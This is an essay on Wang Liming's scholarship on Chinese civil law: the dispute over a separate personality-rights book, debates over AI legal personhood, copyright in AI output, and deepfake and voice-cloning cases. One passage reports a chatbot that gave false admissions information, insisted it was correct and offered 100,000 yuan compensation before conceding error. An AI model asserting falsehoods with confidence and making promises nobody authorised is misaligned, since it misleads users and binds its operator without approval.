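# Wang Liming on AI legislation and personality rights in Chinese civil law

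## Wang Liming and the dispute over a separate book on personality rights

Wang Liming is a Chinese scholar of civil law, the branch of law that governs relations between private parties, and a professor at the law school of Renmin University of China in Beijing. Since 2018 he has also written about how artificial intelligence affects civil law. For most of two decades he campaigned for China's Civil Code to include a separate book on personality rights, which are private rights that protect the person rather than property, such as the rights to life, name, portrait, reputation and privacy. The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, adopted the Code with that book in it on 28 May 2020, and the Code took effect on 1 January 2021. Wang's main opponent over the separate book was Liang Huixing of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who had sat with him on the drafting group.

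### Wang's career and his part in the drafting

The author's note to Wang (2016), *人格权的积极确权模式探讨* ("On the Positive Confirmation of Personality Rights"), lists him as a doctor of law, a professor at Renmin and a researcher at the university's centre for civil and commercial law. *Xinmin Weekly* (新民周刊) reported in June 2020 that in September 2015 he was also executive vice-president of the university and president of the civil law research society.

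Liang, Wang's opponent in the dispute, gives a detailed account of Wang's part in the drafting in *中国大陆制定民法典的几个问题* ("Some Questions on Making a Civil Code in Mainland China"). He recalls that in January 1998 a vice-chairman of the NPC Standing Committee invited five professors, including Wang and himself, to discuss whether China was ready for a civil code. All five thought it was, and both men joined the resulting nine-member working group. The group planned to finish a contract law and a property law first, and the code by 2010. China's entry into the World Trade Organization upset this timetable, because the NPC's chairman now wanted a complete draft within 2002. In January 2002 the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's drafting office, divided the work among six people, giving Liang the general part, the general law of obligations, and contracts, and Wang personality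 rights and torts.

Wang was therefore defending a book he had drafted. When experts met that April, they agreed on eight books and split over two, personality rights and intellectual property. The Commission's draft of December 2002 nonetheless included a Book Four on personality rights, with 29 articles. The legislature never passed that draft and went back to making separate statutes. Many more people and institutions worked on the 2020 text, including the Supreme People's Court, the procuratorate (the state prosecution service) and the Ministry of Justice, so calling Wang its author would overstate his role.

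### What the terms mean and where Book Four stands

A civil subject is a person or organisation that can hold rights and bear duties in civil law. In China these are natural persons, legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations. Shen Chunyao, who headed the Legislative Affairs Commission, gave legislators official definitions of personality rights and tort liability in *关于《民法典各分编（草案）》的说明* ("Explanation of the Draft Books of the Civil Code") (Shen, 2018). He defined personality rights as the rights that civil subjects enjoy in their specific personality interests, and tort liability as the legal consequence that a civil subject must bear for infringing the rights and interests of another. Tort liability is thus the duty to answer for harm wrongfully done outside a contract.

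Violating a personality right is usually also a tort, which is why lawyers could disagree for so long about where the rules belong. The Code has 1,260 articles in seven books, which Jiang (2021), in *The Three Myths of Tort Law in the Chinese Civil Code*, lists as general provisions, property, contracts, personality, family, succession and torts. The general provisions contain the rules that apply to all the later books, including who counts as a civil subject, how one person can act for another, and when a claim lapses. Personality rights and torts have separate books. Earlier codes in the continental European tradition had placed rules on personality among the rules on persons, in the law of torts, or in both.

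### The German model

China took most of its civil law concepts from Germany, and the German Civil Code has five books, none of them on personality rights. Opponents concluded that a separate book would be novelty for its own sake. Wang, in *人格权制度在中国民法典中的地位* ("The Place of Personality Rights in China's Civil Code", 2003), answered that the structure of codes has always changed with the societies that make them, and pointed to the Dutch and Russian codes of the 1990s. He argued that the German drafters left the subject out because nobody had a finished theory of it at the end of the nineteenth century. German judges later had to fill the gap. In 1954 the Federal Court of Justice relied on the dignity and freedom clauses of the post-war constitution to hold that a newspaper had violated a client's personality rights by printing a letter from his lawyer.

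Wang also argued for a separate book from the structure of a civil code, which is organized by type of right after its general part. Rights in things and claims against debtors each have a book, but personality rights, which he ranked above both, had none. He called this a habit of valuing things over people. He also cited a Chinese precedent, the 1986 General Principles of Civil Law, which gave personal rights their own section alongside property, obligations and intellectual property.

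Liang agreed with Wang about the importance of personality rights but denied that it had any bearing on how the code should be arranged. In his view, whether a law respects human dignity depends on its rules, and the same rules protect people equally well in a chapter or in a book. He argued that a code should be ordered logically because this would lead different courts to the same rule. China had many judges, their training was uneven, and many were open to pressure from outside the law. Liang wrote that the drafters of the 1986 statute had listed rights in that way because they had no better option, and that the statute earned its praise for what it protected rather than for a section heading.

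Liang's argument is stronger on this point, because Wang shows only that China was free to depart from the German plan, not that it should.

### Capacity, rights and the law of torts

Wang discussed at greatest length the objection that personality rights are inseparable from the person. They begin at birth and end at death, and nobody can sell or renounce them. On this view, they belong in the chapter on natural persons, next to the rules on legal capacity.

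Wang replied that the Chinese word for personality (*renge*) has two meanings. It can mean the capacity to hold civil rights and bear civil duties, or it can mean particular interests, such as those in one's life, name or privacy, that the law protects as rights. Capacity is equal for everyone, and no wrongdoer can damage it. Libel damages a person's reputation, but the person remains as much a civil subject as before. If reputation were merely part of capacity, Wang argued, tort law would have nothing to protect. He added that companies also have names and reputations, which a chapter on natural persons could not cover, and that some personality rights can be separated from their holder. For example, a person can license the use of a portrait, and a company can transfer its name.

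Liang's most searching question was how the rules in the general part could ever apply to a book on personality rights. Those rules, on legal transactions, agency and time limits, are supposed to govern every later book. People acquire and dispose of property through transactions, but they don't acquire a right to life that way. According to *Xinmin Weekly*, by 2015 Liang was also stressing that personality rights are hard to define precisely, that their holders can hardly exercise them actively, and that people would have them even if no statute mentioned the concept.

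The Code supports part of each man's position. Article 992 forbids anyone to renounce, transfer or bequeath a personality right, but Article 993 allows people to license their name or portrait. A portrait licence is a contract, so the rules on transactions apply to it, and the person who grants it plainly exercises a right. Liang's description holds for life, body and health. The drafters answered his question about time limits in Article 995, which makes the general part fit Book Four by exempting a victim's claims to have an infringement stopped, or to receive an apology, from the ordinary limitation rules.

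Opponents said that tort law was enough, since a personality right has practical meaning only once someone has infringed it. Wang again cited the portrait licence as a counterexample. He then argued that tort law attaches consequences to the violation of a right but cannot establish what the right is. Without a list of rights set out in advance, judges would have to decide case by case which interests deserve protection, and citizens would not know which rights they have. He also thought that an apology or the restoration of a good name falls outside the law of obligations, since an obligation is in essence a claim to something of monetary value. Liang rejected this last argument, noting that every Chinese textbook defines an obligation as a claim that another person do or refrain from doing something, which includes making an apology.

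Wang admitted that the two books might repeat each other and proposed dividing the material between them. The personality book would state the rights to life and health briefly and leave the detail to the tort book. For the other rights, the personality book would set out their content, exercise and limits, and the tort book would deal with the consequences of violating them.

### Yin Tian's objection from the constitution

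Yin Tian, a law professor at Peking University, thought both camps had started from a mistake. Yin (2003) argued in *论人格权的本质* ("On the Nature of Personality Rights") that personality is the general legal standing a constitution grants to every human being, that personality rights express that standing in terms of rights, and that civil law can protect these rights but cannot create them. Wang had written that Chinese law had never recognised personality rights before the 1986 statute, and that they exist as civil rights only because a law confirms them. Yin asked whether the Chinese people had really had no right to life until 1986.

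Yin drew the opposite conclusion from Wang about the German judgments. He argued that if the Federal Court of Justice had to rely on the constitution to find a general right of personality, then the right was a constitutional one. In his view, a separate book would lower its status by placing it beside property and debts. It would also stop civil courts from drawing rules from the constitution, which would weaken the protection of rights such as education and religious freedom. Yin preferred a section on the protection of personality within the chapter on natural persons. He would have excluded companies from it because he regarded their names and reputations as property. The 2002 draft was easy for him to criticize on this point because one of its articles declared the human dignity and personal freedom of legal persons inviolable.

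Yin's prediction about the courts can be tested against the case of Qi Yuling, which Jiang describes. A schoolmate intercepted Qi's letter of admission to a vocational school, attended under Qi's name and took the bank job that came with the diploma. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court held that the schoolmate owed damages for violating Qi's constitutional right to education, but in 2008 it withdrew that ruling. Yin had wanted courts to remain able to enforce constitutional rights in this way, but that possibility ended twelve years before Book Four existed, for reasons unconnected with it. His complaint about companies had some effect, or at least proved sound. The Code protects companies' names and reputations, but Article 990 reserves the open-ended protection of liberty and dignity for natural persons.

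### Positive confirmation and new technology

Wang restated his case in 2016, arguing that modern civil law was moving from passive protection of the person to positive confirmation of rights. Under passive protection, a victim sues after an injury and a judge decides whether the interest deserves a remedy, while positive confirmation means that the legislature names the right in advance. He held that a separate book on personality rights would complement tort law without weakening it.

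Privacy is his best illustration. Wang and Xiong (2021) trace its legal recognition in *Personality Rights in China's New Civil Code*. The 1986 statute did not mention it. From 1988 courts could protect it only where a disclosure also hurt someone's reputation. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court recognised it as an interest in its own right, and in 2009 the legislature listed it among civil rights. In February 2020 China's official database held 89,482 judgments containing the word "privacy", 26 of them decided before 2009. That comparison exaggerates the growth, because Chinese courts began to publish judgments online systematically only in the 2010s. The history is also awkward for Wang's theory, because the law that first listed privacy as a right was the Tort Liability Law, the kind of statute that he had said could not confirm rights.

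Wang wrote the article with Bingwan Xiong, a colleague at Renmin, and they base the case for Book Four on two social changes. As Chinese people grew richer, they began to demand respect for their dignity and privacy as well as a livelihood. At the same time, technology made dignity and privacy easier to violate. In the nineteenth century, photography and the popular press had prompted lawyers to build protections into tort law. Wang and Xiong argue that those protections are inadequate for the internet, mass data collection and biomedicine, because people now also trade in their own image and information and because online harm spreads before a court can hear a case. They cite the "human flesh search", in which internet users work together to find and publish a stranger's identity. In what was reportedly the first such case to reach a Chinese court, internet users had published the name,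 home address and phone number of an unfaithful husband whose wife had killed herself. He lost his job and was physically assaulted. The court held that extramarital affairs, however immoral, fall within the scope of privacy.

Wang had made a shorter version of this argument in 2003, using the examples of pinhole cameras, cloning and genetic information from a single hair. The argument supports detailed, up-to-date rules but does not settle where in the law they belong. For example, the article cites a case in which the writer Yang Jiang obtained an order in 2013 stopping an auction of her late husband's private letters. The court relied on the Civil Procedure Law, years before Book Four was enacted.

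### From the 2015 meeting to adoption

Work on a civil code resumed in March 2015. On 15 September the Legislative Affairs Commission gathered fewer than thirty people to discuss a draft of the general part. When the chair asked Wang about a separate book on personality rights, he said it would be the ideal solution. Liang objected at once, *Xinmin Weekly* reports. The plan sent to the Communist Party leadership in June 2016 listed five books to follow the general part, but did not include one on personality rights. Liang took its absence from the official explanation as a rejection. Wang's side noticed that the list ended with *deng*, "and so on".

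In 2017 the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate supported the separate book at a seminar on a proposed text. That autumn the report to the Party's 19th Congress named personality rights alongside personal and property rights. By then Liang's opposition had become political. He warned repeatedly that the book copied Ukraine's civil code and could bring on a "color revolution" like the Ukrainian upheaval of 2014. Wang and Xiong, who are parties to the dispute, reply that the Chinese proposal is older than the Ukrainian code.

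The book had its first reading on 27 August 2018. Shen justified it by citing the importance of personality rights, the wording of the Party congress and the constitution's protection of dignity, and told legislators that it did not touch citizens' political or social rights. Liang had rejected importance as a criterion, and Shen did not answer his question about the general part. Shen also rejected a book on intellectual property, partly because that field was still changing too fast for a stable code. Wang and Xiong, however, count rapid change as a reason in favour of Book Four.

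### Objections that outlived adoption

The old disagreement about torts has returned as a question of interpretation. Jiang finds it unclear whether a claim under Book Four is independent or really a tort claim. A victim who wants compensation must still rely on the tort book and usually has to prove fault. To that extent, the critics were right that protection depends on tort law. A victim who only wants the infringement to stop can rely on Article 995, but scholars dispute whether the article creates a separate type of claim. Peng and Li (2025), in *人格权法自主知识创新的理论基础与制度表达* ("Theoretical Foundations and Institutional Embodiments of Innovation in Personality Rights Law"), think it appears to create one, and cite colleagues who disagree. Peng and Li defend the separate book with much the same distinction between capacity and rights that Wang drew in 2003.

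Peng and Li are more concerned with speed. They point to Article 997, which lets a person ask a court to forbid an infringement that is under way or about to happen. Some scholars treat such an order as an interim measure that lapses unless the applicant goes on to sue, but Peng and Li regard it as an independent procedure that can end the matter without a lawsuit. Book Four gives victims something that tort law did not if Peng and Li are right, but otherwise it largely restates the power the court had already used for Yang Jiang.

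## Whether an AI system can be a person in civil law

While the Code was still in draft, Wang discussed how AI would affect it in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* (2018) ("New Challenges to Civil Law in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), a six-page essay published in *Oriental Law* (东方法学). The subject was fashionable. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, had published a national AI plan that called for clear rules on AI as a legal subject, and later that year Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen. Wang wanted the new Code to restrain harmful uses of AI while leaving room for the technology to develop. He ended with the economist Yang Xiaokai's warning that a country that copies technology but neglects its institutions can lose the advantage of having started late.

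The essay's five parts cover civil subjects, personality rights, property in data, intellectual property and tort liability. Much of it consists of questions for legislators, but Wang did answer the question of whether a robot can be a civil subject.

### Wang's reasons for refusing personhood

Civil law distinguishes civil subjects from the objects of their rights, such as houses and cars. Wang asked whether robots are subjects or objects. He cited and disagreed with Yuan Zeng, a legal scholar who had argued in the same journal in 2017 that AI should have a limited legal personality. Wang thought the law should keep its existing list of civil subjects for now.

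Wang gave three reasons against recognizing robots as legal persons. First, people create robots, so robots are objects in civil law. A robot may do a person's work, but its algorithms determine what it does, and it lacks a human being's capacity for independent thought. Second, a robot cannot yet hold rights or bear duties on its own. Third, recognition is unnecessary because the statutes on product quality and torts already hold a robot's creator or manager liable for the harm it causes.

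Wang limited this conclusion to the present. He thought robots might later match or surpass human consciousness and might then hold rights and bear duties within a certain scope, which could make it feasible to recognize them as civil subjects.

That concession undermines part of his first reason. A robot that thinks as well as a person will still be something that people made, so if its origin rules it out today, it always will. People also create companies, and companies are civil subjects. The rest of that reason is the claim about thought, and Wang's position on it is unclear. Just before stating his conclusion, he wrote that robots are no longer entirely tools, have a degree of consciousness and can make simple declarations of intent. A declaration of intent is an expression of will meant to have legal effect, such as an offer to buy a car. A robot that could make one would already be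 doing something that the law reserves for civil subjects. Wang may have meant that robots do not yet have enough consciousness, but he did not say how much would be enough.

Wang's evidence for partial consciousness is also thin, and it weakens his case. He cites robots shown at a 2016 conference in Beijing that could recognise faces and imitate emotions, an estimate that robots may one day reach half of human intelligence, and the robot Sophia. Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On the Civil Subject Status of Artificial Intelligence"), points out that Sophia's apparent intelligence came from a team that had planned its interviews in advance.

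The second reason, that robots cannot yet hold rights or bear duties, is close to circular, because the law confers this ability. A company could not own land until the law allowed it to. Wang's refusal therefore depends mostly on his third reason, that existing law is adequate.

### Companies, infants and consciousness

Sun Zhanli's *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* ("An Analysis of the Legal Personality of Intelligent Robots," 2018, in the same issue as Wang's essay) holds that a robot must have autonomous consciousness and be able to express intent to acquire legal personality. But if companies can be persons without a mind, it is not obvious why a machine should need one. Sun's test would also exclude companies unless someone can explain where a company's will comes from.

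Feng Jie (2019), in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("Jurisprudential Reflections on the Legal Status of AI"), sets two conditions for being a person in law. The factual condition is that the candidate must be able to understand rights and duties and to choose or adjust its conduct accordingly. The normative condition is that there must be good reason for the law to grant the status. A company meets the factual condition through its directors and other officers, because the law counts what they do under the company's charter as the company's own acts. The will involved is always a human will. A robot has no such humans inside it and acts on its own processing. If the law attributes acts between a robot and a person at all, it attributes the robot's acts to the person, rather than the person's acts to the robot.

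Feng thinks robots are more like animals. A chimpanzee beaten for stealing a banana learns that stealing has bad results, but not that it is wrong. In Feng's view, a robot likewise registers permission and punishment as facts and has no notion of what it ought to do. This argument develops Wang's remark about algorithms further than Wang did.

Shi's counterexample is a human who lacks legal capacity to act, such as a small child. A newborn understands no duties but has the right to inherit a house. Wang's own work on personality rights supports Shi's point, since he insisted that everyone has an equal capacity to hold rights. Feng could answer that a guardian acts for the child, much as a director acts for a company. But the legislature could also appoint a human guardian for a machine. *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* (2024) ("Rethinking on Establishing the Legal Subject Status of Artificial Intelligence")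 proposes this, treating AI as a person of limited capacity. Consciousness therefore does not settle the question. Feng's normative condition is more important, and Feng and Shi agree on the test, which is that the law should grant personhood only if doing so serves human interests.

### Limited personality and the robot's money

In *基于功能性视角的人工智能法律人格再审视* (2020) ("Revisiting the Legal Personality of AI from the Functional Perspective"), Yuan restates his position that legal personality is a device the law extends when practical problems call for it, as the history of the company shows. He would give AI a limited personality, combined with a rule he calls "piercing the AI veil". The phrase is adapted from "piercing the corporate veil", where a court makes shareholders pay a company's debts. Piercing is an exception in company law, but Yuan makes it the primary rule for assigning responsibility.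 It is therefore unclear how much the personality would accomplish, since the law would routinely hold the people behind the AI responsible.

Feng also objects to the word "limited". A company has fewer rights than a human being and cannot go to prison, but it is fully a legal subject. Whether something can have rights at all is a yes-or-no question, separate from how many rights it has.

Shi worked out in more detail how a robot could pay its debts. Shi would add robots to the Code as a fourth kind of civil subject, though people could still own them. Every robot would leave the factory with compulsory insurance as its starting assets, much like a company's registered capital. The owner would hold the robot's earnings and could dispose of them. If the robot harmed someone, the victim could draw first on the insurance and then on the earnings. After a payout, the owner could insure the robot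 again. If the insurer refused, the robot would have to withdraw from civil activity, and an owner who let it continue would be jointly liable for the consequences.

Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Legal Research"), replies that insurance or a compensation fund is still human money, so the liability remains human. The same objection would apply to companies, whose capital also comes from people, yet lawyers still speak of a company's debts. The relevant question is whether the arrangement protects the owner's other property. Shi's scheme appears to protect it as long as the insurance is valid, so a victim with heavy losses could go without full compensation. Feng illustrates the danger with a dog owner who sets aside a sum as the dog's "independent property" and tells the person the dog has bitten to claim no more than that. Compulsory car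 insurance already spreads losses without making the car a person.

Shi's conclusion is close to Wang's. Shi finds no theoretical obstacle to personhood but concludes that it is not urgent, because copyright law and the rules on traffic accidents can deal with the practical problems without it. Neither supports personhood for now, and they disagree mainly about how to describe that option.

### Poems without a poet

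Wang's main example outside tort law was *阳光失了玻璃窗*, a poetry collection published in May 2017 and credited to Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot. He saw three possible copyright holders: the software's inventor, the machine's owner, or the machine itself. He wrote that since a machine is not a civil subject, the rights can only go to its owner. He added that if AI reached human ability in creative work, lawyers could discuss recognising it as a subject in that field alone.

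The argument excludes the machine but is no reason to prefer the owner to the inventor. Shi (2018) offers a reason in *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* ("On Copyright Protection for Works Created by Intelligent Robots"), treating the robot as an instrument under its owner's control, so that the owner creates the work indirectly. Liu disputes that there is a work to own. Copyright protects original works of human thought, and Liu holds that a program that combines words from a stored vocabulary, without understanding love or loneliness, does not produce one.

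Chinese judges have since taken a different approach. On 27 November 2023 (Chen, 2024, *以中國大陸地區AIGC第一案為視角談人工智能及其生成物的著作權法問題*, "Copyright Questions on AI and Its Output, from Mainland China's First Case"), the Beijing Internet Court decided a dispute over a picture of a young woman at dusk. The plaintiff, Li, had made it with the image generator Stable Diffusion and posted it online. The defendant cropped out Li's watermark and used the picture to illustrate an article. According to the court's *涉人工智能典型案例* ("Model Cases Involving AI", 2025), Li had selected the model, written prompts for what the picture should and should not contain, set the parameters and adjusted the results. When the court had the process repeated, changing a single prompt or parameter produced a different picture. The court held that Li's choices made the picture an original work protected by copyright.

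The court reached the same conclusion as Wang on personhood, because the Copyright Law allows only natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations to be authors. But it gave the rights to Li because of Li's creative choices, not because of who owned the software. If a customer produces a poem by repeatedly prompting a company's chatbot and revising the results, Wang's rule favours the company, while the court's favours the customer. The court's rule fits the purpose of copyright better, though it is little help when a machine produces a poem at the touch of a button. Liu was right that originality must come from a person, but wrong to conclude that AI output can never qualify.

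### The abused companion

In his discussion of personality rights, Wang asked whether robots would have such rights if the law one day recognised them as subjects. He also asked whether an abused companion robot could claim a violation of its rights, but did not answer.

The Code distinguishes between companies and natural persons. A robot with a company's kind of personality could perhaps sue over its name, but it would have no obvious claim over a beating, because it would lack the protection of liberty and dignity. To give it such a claim, the legislature would have to treat it like a natural person, and the case for doing so would depend on whether it could suffer. Consciousness therefore matters far more here than it does for owning property or signing contracts. Liu is sure that machines feel nothing, and ranks them below ants in this respect. Feng observes that the law can protect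 something without giving it rights, as the German constitution does with animals. The law could therefore ban cruelty to robots without making them persons, if there were a reason to do so.

### False problems and a chatbot's promise

Liu's larger complaint is that scholars were inventing problems. Liu, a specialist in criminal law, calls Sophia a publicity stunt and thinks the question of legal personality that scholars drew from it is a false one. Liu compares writing rules for conscious machines to writing them for extraterrestrials, and doubts that machines more intelligent than people would accept the rules. Liu also asks what a robot's rights would mean in practice, including whether a developer would need the program's consent to edit it and whether anyone could still own it.

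Wang did not support personhood, but he took Sophia seriously and believed that AI posed new challenges to civil law. Liu thinks AI challenges only the application of old rules to new situations. A case in Hangzhou partly supports both views. *Zhejiang Law News* (浙江法治报) reported in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) ("China's First Tort Suit over a Generative AI 'Hallucination'") that in June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot replied that the information was correct and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After the user showed it the university's own admissions information, it replied that it had been wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that ran the chatbot.

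In a judgment that Seagull Song and Wang Mo date to December 2025, the court held that the promise was not a declaration of intent by either the AI or the company. AI is not a civil subject, so it cannot make such a declaration or serve as the company's messenger, agent or representative. The company had not used the model as a tool to express its own intent. Social convention and business practice gave the user no reasonable ground to rely on a randomly generated promise, and nothing showed that the company had agreed to be bound by the model's output. The court also rejected the tort claim, and neither side appealed.

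The ruling contradicts Wang's remark that robots can make simple declarations of intent, but it supports his conclusion. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, comments in the same report that the dispute over the promise was in substance about whether AI is an independent civil subject. In his summary, the court reasoned that AI is not biologically human and that current law has not given it the status of a civil subject. The court's reasoning did not depend on whether the chatbot was conscious. The question did need a judge, as Wang had expected, but the existing law of declarations was enough to answer it, as Liu had expected. The last two of the court's points suggest that a company which publicly undertook to honour its chatbot's promises might lose a similar case.

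The court applied existing law, so its ruling does not settle whether legislators should change it. *人工智能自主交易行为的私法规制* (2024) ("Private Law Regulation of the Autonomous Trading Behavior of Artificial Intelligence") proposes making AI an "electronic legal person" that can form valid declarations within a specific field. Declarations outside that field would need a human representative's approval. The Hangzhou promise would probably still be invalid under this scheme, because offering compensation is not part of answering questions about universities.

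Other scholars reject AI personhood for reasons that no technical progress could change. Yang Lixin, Wang's colleague at Renmin, and Fanaei (2023) argue in *Legal Status of Intelligent Robots in Chinese Law* that robots lack the biological elements of a person. Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025), in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* ("An Ontological Analysis of the Subject Status of Generative AI"), rule out personhood to defend the unique dignity of human beings. Advances in AI could weaken Wang's position more than theirs, because he based it partly on what robots could do in 2018.

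Wang has kept writing about AI since the Code took effect, but mainly about questions other than personhood. The summary of Wang (2022), *New Challenges Posed by Robots to China's Civil Code*, lists privacy, data, intellectual property and tort liability, and does not mention the status of robots. In 2026 he published *再论生成式人工智能的侵权风险及其应对* ("Re-examining Infringement Risks and Countermeasures in Generative Artificial Intelligence") in a journal column he hosts on the Civil Code and AI. Neither indicates that he has changed his mind about personhood, but this is weak evidence that he still holds every part of the 2018 argument.

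## Deepfakes, copied voices and personal data under the Civil Code

The section on personality rights in Wang's 2018 essay is mostly about what people can do to one another using machines. Someone can fly a camera drone to a stranger's window, and the victim often cannot find out who flew it. Phone software can track its owner's movements. In one Chinese case, offenders used AI to crack verification codes within milliseconds and obtain personal information. Face recognition was being used for payments, finding fugitives and even dispensing toilet paper. AI products could also imitate a person's voice, expressions and movements, and Wang thought that doing this without consent could violate personality rights.

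People now call the last of these threats a deepfake, meaning an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Wang did not use the word, and he gave no test for how closely an imitation must resemble the person.

### Portrait, voice and personal information

Article 1018 of the Code defines a portrait as the external image of a particular natural person, in a video, sculpture, drawing or other medium, by which others can identify that person. The image need not be realistic. In one of the model cases that the Beijing Internet Court published in September 2025, a member of a photographers' chat group had used AI to turn another member's profile picture into revealing anime-style images. The court found a violation of the portrait right because the group could tell who was meant from the face shape, the pose and the surrounding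 conversation. The defendant had also privately sent the victim images of a figure with three arms and wooden-looking legs. For those, the court relied on the general protection of human dignity in Article 990.

Article 1019 forbids violating a portrait right "by means of vilification, defamation, or forgery by using information technology" (World Intellectual Property Organization translation, WIPO 2025). Making, using or publishing a portrait requires the subject's consent unless the law provides otherwise, even if no one profits. Owning the copyright in a photograph does not remove this requirement.

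The Code covers voices in a single sentence of Article 1023, which applies the rules protecting portraits to a natural person's voice "mutatis mutandis", or with the necessary changes. It does not specify those changes. Liu Jingqi (2025), in *声音保护"参照适用"的教义解释* ("Doctrinal Interpretation of the 'Reference Application' Rule for Voice Protection"), proposes that courts follow the portrait rules except where voices differ from portraits in how they are infringed or how much protection they deserve. In those cases, Liu proposes that courts weigh the factors in Article 998, which include the parties' occupations, the degree of fault and how far the infringement spread.

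Articles 1032 and 1033 protect a person's undisturbed private life and the spaces, activities and information the person wants to keep from others. China Justice Observer's *Civil Code of China* (2020) lists the forbidden acts as "spying, intrusion, disclosing or publishing the relevant information". A drone operator who films through a bedroom window therefore violates privacy even if nobody else sees the footage.

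Personal information is a broader category, which Article 1034 defines as any recorded information that identifies a natural person, alone or combined with other information, expressly including biometric data. Article 1035 requires consent for collecting and using it, subject to legal exceptions. Article 1036 allows reasonable use of information that is already public, unless the person objects or the use harms a major interest of theirs. People can inspect, copy and correct their information under Article 1037, and have it deleted if someone has handled it unlawfully. Articles 1038 and 1039 require those who hold it, including state bodies, to keep it safe or confidential.

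Wang and Xiong describe the interest in personal information as covering several claims, each of which can become a right once the law recognises it. They list simulation by AI among the technologies that raise hard ethical questions, and they group faces and voices with fingerprints and genomes as biological data that others can misuse and manipulate. On this view, a deepfake can wrong someone from the moment the recordings are collected, before any video exists. They also point to safeguards for people who license their portraits. Article 1021 resolves doubts about such a licence in the person's favour, and Article 1022 lets the person withdraw it for good reason. An actor who had agreed to a digital double could rely on both articles.

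Wang and Xiong rely on Article 990 for threats the drafters did not foresee, and would have judges balance the interests of the victim, the other party and the public. This approach fits poorly with Wang's earlier objection to leaving such decisions to judges.

### The voice actor and the AI companion

The leading case on copied voices concerned a voice actor, Yin, who had recorded audio works for a media company. The company owned the copyright in the recordings and gave the audio to a software company, which used one recording to build a product that could read any text aloud in Yin's voice. Another firm bought the product and offered it on its platform. Yin then found the voice in videos on several popular apps.

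In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for Yin. It held that the legal protection of a person's voice extends to an AI voice if the public, or the public in the relevant field, can connect it to that person by its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. The judges compared the two voices at a hearing and found them highly consistent. The court also held that the media company's copyright did not include the right to let others process Yin's voice with AI.

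Yin had claimed 600,000 yuan. According to WIPO, the court set the loss at 250,000 yuan and ordered the media company and the software company to pay it jointly. The platform firm owed no damages because it had paid a reasonable price and had reason to believe that the product was authorised, but it still had to apologise, as did the software company. Requiring an apology from a firm that was not at fault gives some support to scholars who read Article 995 as creating claims separate from tort.

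The AI companion case, filed in 2020, involved a bookkeeping app whose users could create a virtual companion, choose its name and picture, and decide whether it was their partner, sibling or parent. Many users chose the same celebrity. The company sorted these companions by relationship and recommended them to other users. It also let users "train" the companion by uploading text and pictures. The software selected flirtatious lines and images from these uploads to send in chats.

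The court found that the company had violated the celebrity's rights to name and portrait, and the general right protecting dignity and freedom. Users had projected the celebrity's whole persona onto the character, and could feel that they were really interacting with the celebrity. The court rejected the company's argument that it was a neutral provider of technology, because the company's rules and algorithms had organised the users' work. It ordered the company to apologise publicly and pay damages for financial loss and emotional distress, but the court's summary does not state the sums. The company appealed but then withdrew the appeal.

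The users had built the companions themselves and presumably knew they were not talking to the celebrity, so the wrong did not depend on deception. A label saying "made by AI" would probably not have protected the company from liability.

### An advertisement with a swapped face and a cloned voice

Suppose a seller of vitamin pills publishes a video in which software has put a well-known doctor's face on an actor's body and cloned the doctor's voice to recommend the pills. The portrait right covers the face, and Article 1023 covers the voice. A caption with the doctor's name would also involve the right to a name. If the advertisement makes the doctor look like a quack, the doctor can also claim for damage to reputation. The photographs and recordings fed into the software contain personal information.

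The doctor has to show that viewers can recognise the face and the voice. The seller then needs to point to consent or a legal exception. To stop the video quickly, the doctor can apply for an order under Article 997, with evidence that the infringement is under way or imminent and that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair. The legal scholar Han Qiang told *Xinmin Weekly* that prima facie evidence is enough for this order, whereas a finding of tort liability requires a complete chain of proof. The doctor can also demand an apology, and if the seller refuses, Article 1000 lets the court publish the judgment at the seller's expense.

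Damages are harder to obtain, because the doctor usually has to prove fault as well as loss. Under Article 1182, damages can be based on the victim's loss or the infringer's profit, and a judge sets the amount if neither can be proved. Article 1183 allows compensation for emotional distress only if the distress is serious. Xu Wei (2025) notes in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* ("On Damages for Infringement by Generative AI Service Providers") that most people never planned to sell the use of their image, so they can hardly prove a financial loss. A well-known doctor could at least point to the usual endorsement fee.

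The Beijing court has decided a very similar case. The plaintiff, Li, was known for work on education and parenting. In 2024 an influencer posted videos that combined footage of Li's lectures with a cloned voice to sell a shop's books on family education. The court held the shop jointly liable because it had commissioned the promotion, profited from it and failed to check whether Li had agreed. Li therefore did not have to find out who had operated the cloning software.

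The actor whose body appears in the video has a weaker claim. In another of the model cases, a company had taken videos by a blogger, Liao, replaced Liao's face and sold the results as face-swap templates. The court rejected the portrait claim because the public would no longer recognise Liao, and because make-up, costume, lighting and camera cuts can be separated from a person. But the company had processed Liao's facial information without consent to make the swap, so it had to apologise and pay damages. The court added that a portrait can extend to distinctive body parts and highly recognisable movements. This covers part of what Wang had worried about in 2018, though the Code mentions voices but not movements.

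These rules work badly when nobody knows who made the deepfake and no seller is involved, because a court order or a judgment for damages can only be enforced against an identified defendant. The victim can ask the platform to take the video down, but copies may survive elsewhere. Wang had noticed the same difficulty of identifying the person responsible with drones, and the Code's detailed list of rights does little to solve it. The requirement that a voice be recognisable also leaves a gap. If a company blends the voices of a hundred speakers into one that nobody can recognise, none of them can use Article 1023, and they would have to rely on the rules about personal information.

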